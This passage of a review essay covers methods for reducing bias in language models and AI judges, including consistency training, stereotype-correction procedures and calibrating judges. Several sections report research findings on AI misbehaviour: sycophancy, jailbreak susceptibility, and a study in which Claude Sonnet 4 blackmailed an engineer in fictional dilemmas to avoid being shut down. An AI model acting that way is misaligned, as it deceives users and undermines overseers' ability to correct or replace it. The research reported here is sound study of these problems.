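where *p* is the rate with the suggestion (0.40), *q* is the rate without it (0.05), and *T* is 1 if the response picks the suggested option and 0 if it doesn't. Following the suggestion earns −0.21 and ignoring it earns +0.14, so the model learns to follow it less often. The reward shrinks to nothing as the two rates converge. If the model picked the suggested option less often than it would without the suggestion, the signs would reverse, which should discourage overcorrection.

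This method reduced the average held-out bias in both models and mostly preserved their tendency to mention the cue. But it was less effective than the standard method against the bias used in training, and gpt-oss-20b still became less likely to mention the cue for that bias. In principle, the method could also handle position bias by pulling the rates for both orders towards their average, but the experiments didn't test this because they always used a clean prompt.

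### When the lesson does not suit the next problem

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether training against one kind of failure helps with quite different ones. They trained Google's Gemma 3 27B to resist sycophancy, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to answer harmful requests) or frustration (distressed-sounding responses after a user repeatedly rejects the model's work).

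| Trained against | Follows a wrong suggestion (untrained model = 1) | Answers harmful requests | Frustration score (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 |
| Sycophancy | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 |
| Frustration | 0.94 | 87% | 0.54 |

Training on jailbreaks more than halved sycophancy but had no effect on jailbreaks themselves in this model. Training against frustration made the model far more likely to answer harmful requests. Gautam and colleagues think it had learned to stay calm and keep helping under pressure, which is the wrong response to someone asking for help with a weapon. They think training against one problem also reduces another when both need the same correction, but worsens it when they need opposite corrections.

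Other differences may have contributed, because the sycophancy training matched the model's internal activity, whereas the other two matched its responses. The results also come from a single model. But the explanation is plausible and would apply in medicine. A model trained to keep its diagnosis when a patient insists on another might also keep it when the patient reports an important new symptom.

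Gautam and colleagues also cite *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) for the finding that the method can reinforce bad behaviour a model already has. That is a natural risk of using the model's own answers as the standard.

### Teaching a procedure, or the reasons behind it

*Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) taught models a procedure for correcting social stereotypes. It adapted five techniques that psychologists have used to reduce prejudice in people and turned each into three steps. In one technique, the model recognises that a statement relies on a stereotype, reflects on why the stereotype may be wrong, and replaces it with a fairer judgment. Given the claim that women are too emotional to lead, the model might conclude that leadership depends on skill and experience. In another, the model imagines a person who contradicts the stereotype.

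The researchers put the procedure in the prompt, trained models on examples of it, had models use it to revise their own answers, or combined these methods. Revision accounted for most of the reduction in bias on all three models tested, and training alone achieved little. The models' scores on general reasoning questions held up. The researchers measured bias as the distance from an unbiased score in either direction, so a model couldn't do well by reversing its stereotypes.

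The researchers tested transfer by training Llama 3.1 8B on examples about gender and measuring stereotypes about other characteristics, such as age and religion. Bias on these other characteristics fell by up to 14.8%, though the paper also gives this figure in percentage points. The transfer is useful but narrow. Every test involved a stereotype, and the procedure starts by looking for one, so the result gives no reason to expect the model to resist anchoring.

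All five techniques worked about equally well, which suggests that their details matter less than something they share. That could be the search for a stereotype, or just a second look at the answer. The experiment can't separate these two explanations because no configuration had the model revise its answer without a technique. Yin and colleagues' generic self-critique helped AI judges without naming a bias, so a second look may well account for part of the effect. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the models process social information differently or have only become better at producing answers that score well.

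*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, gives some evidence that training in reasons carries over better than training on correct behaviour. In tests using fictional dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 acted badly in 22% of scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. To prevent this, the researchers first trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well. This is the equivalent of training on a list of known biases, and it lowered the rate only to 15%.

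They then used responses in which the AI also discussed its values and its reasons for behaving well. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with almost three times as much text. Finally, they tried examples in which a user faced the ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. Three million tokens (pieces of words) of this advice matched the result from 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The model trained on this advice also behaved better in a separate automated audit.

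The quality of the advice was crucial. Before training, Claude had rewritten each response to fit the principles Anthropic wants it to follow. Without this rewriting, the rate was 19%, so changing the subject from the AI's dilemmas to the user's achieved little alone.

None of these scenarios involved a cognitive bias, and blackmailing an engineer is a different problem from overlooking a torn aorta, so the study supports only an analogy. Examples that explain why a colleague's opinion is weak evidence when the colleague hasn't seen the scan might carry over to other biases better than examples in which the model just ignores the opinion. They could also teach the model when to trust a colleague, which a rule against the bandwagon effect can't do. Nobody seems to have tested this with held-out cognitive biases.

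### Correcting the judge's confidence

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* adjusts the AI judge's stated confidence afterwards, without changing the judge itself. A judge is well calibrated if, for example, people prefer the answer it favours in 70% of the cases where it is 70% confident. A judge can be well calibrated overall and still be biased. Suppose it is 70% confident about each of 100 pairs of answers, and people agree with it on 70 of them. If they agree on 30 of the 50 pairs where it favours the longer answer, and on 40 of the other 50, it is overconfident when it favours longer answers and underconfident when it favours shorter ones.

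Multicalibration requires confidence to be accurate within many groups of cases at once. The CaLLM method trains a second, smaller model on pairs of answers that people have already judged. This model uses the judge's confidence and a numerical representation of how the two answers differ to find patterns in the judge's errors. It would learn to lower the judge's confidence from 70% to 60% for the first group above and raise it to 80% for the second. When a correction takes the confidence below 50%, the verdict changes.

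Nobody has to name the groups, and the method comes with a mathematical guarantee. For any group *g*, such as pairs in which the first answer is longer, the remaining bias is at most the largest value of

[*ατ* + *P*(*λφ* + *ψχ*)] / *P*(*g*)

over the ranges of confidence considered. *P* is the share of all cases in the range, and *P*(*g*) is the share that are in both the range and the group. The other terms have these meanings:

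- *ατ* is the calibration error that remains after the correction.
- *λ* is the part of the judge's error that the representation doesn't capture, and *φ* is the part of group membership that it doesn't capture.
- *ψ* measures how poorly the second model approximates the part of group membership that the representation does capture, and *χ* is the systematic error still visible there, plus an allowance for imperfect calibration.

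The product of *λ* and *φ* is small if either is small. For example, a judge may favour answers written by its own family of models. The second model doesn't need to recognise which model wrote an answer if the judge's errors follow a writing style that the representation captures.

The guarantee doesn't help when the representation captures neither the error nor the group. Suppose a judge always gives a 50% chance that people prefer the first answer. People prefer it in 60% of the pairs in one group and 40% in another group of the same size, but the representation is identical for both. The judge looks perfectly calibrated overall, but it is wrong by 10 percentage points in each group and can't be improved. The CaLLM paper proves that no general version of the guarantee can avoid this problem.

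The guarantee is also weaker for rare groups, because the bound divides by the size of the group while the term *τ* shrinks only with the square root of that size. By a rough calculation, the guarantee for a named group that makes up 1% of cases is about five times looser than for one that makes up 25%, so rare biases are difficult for this method as well as for a list.

The researchers tested the method on five sets of human preferences, using Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B as the judge. It reduced the median error by 64% for position, 60% for verbosity and 46% for the judge's preference for its own model family. The best reductions from other methods, such as judging in both orders or adjusting for length, were 36%, 22% and 31%. The judge's agreement with people rose by 4.6 percentage points on average.

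Some of that improvement may have little to do with bias, because the largest dataset had almost 74,000 pairs, enough for the second model to learn a good deal about what people like. Bias here also means disagreement with human preferences, so if people prefer an answer because it is long, the method will teach the judge to prefer long answers too. A hospital would need correct diagnoses to calibrate against, and it might have very few for rare diseases.

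### The case for keeping a list

The CaLLM experiments are also one of the best arguments for naming biases. When the researchers told the second model which pairs belonged to the known groups, error fell further in every comparison. Verbosity errors fell by another 32% on average, and by almost half on the largest dataset. Mathematically, naming a group removes both products from the bound, leaving only *ατ*/*P*(*g*). A general method that covers unknown biases can therefore still benefit from a list of known ones.

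An incomplete list can still be useful. If errors are concentrated as in the fourth row of the coverage table, six names cover 91% of them. Harm may be even more concentrated than errors, because a bias that occasionally leads a doctor to miss a torn aorta does more harm than one that often leads to an unnecessary blood test. The list should then rank biases by harm, which is easier to record than a doctor's state of mind.

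Developers can also update a list. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a search for the biases of a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training. From 50 pairs of answers, the researchers identified six features that the reward model seemed to favour, including needless elaboration and prestigious language. They used these to retrain three reward models, all of which improved on two tests of bias. In the BiasScope experiments, Mistral 7B made errors on 14.3% of test pairs before further training, 20.6% after ordinary training, and 13.3% after training on answers rewritten to exploit its biases. The new list therefore mostly prevented the increase in errors that ordinary training caused.

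Biases found in one model can be relevant to others. BiasScope used ten biases from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to build a harder test, on which GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 75% of the time. The test included only answer pairs that another model had judged wrongly, so this figure exaggerates how often the biases cause errors. The result still suggests that developers needn't start a new list for every model, although they need to check each entry against the new model.

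Choosing warnings by context would make a longer list practical. A program can warn the judge only when an answer cites research, for example, or when one answer is much longer than the other. Suppose each warning in the coverage model appeared in just a fifth of cases, including every case where its bias was at work. The average penalty per name would fall to 0.0004, so 74 names would be worth including, and only 6% of errors would come from unnamed biases.

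That calculation depends on choosing the right warning every time. This may be realistic for citations and length, which a program can measure. It is much less realistic for anchoring or premature closure, because the program would have to detect them from a case record, and experts reading the same case could not agree on whether they were present.
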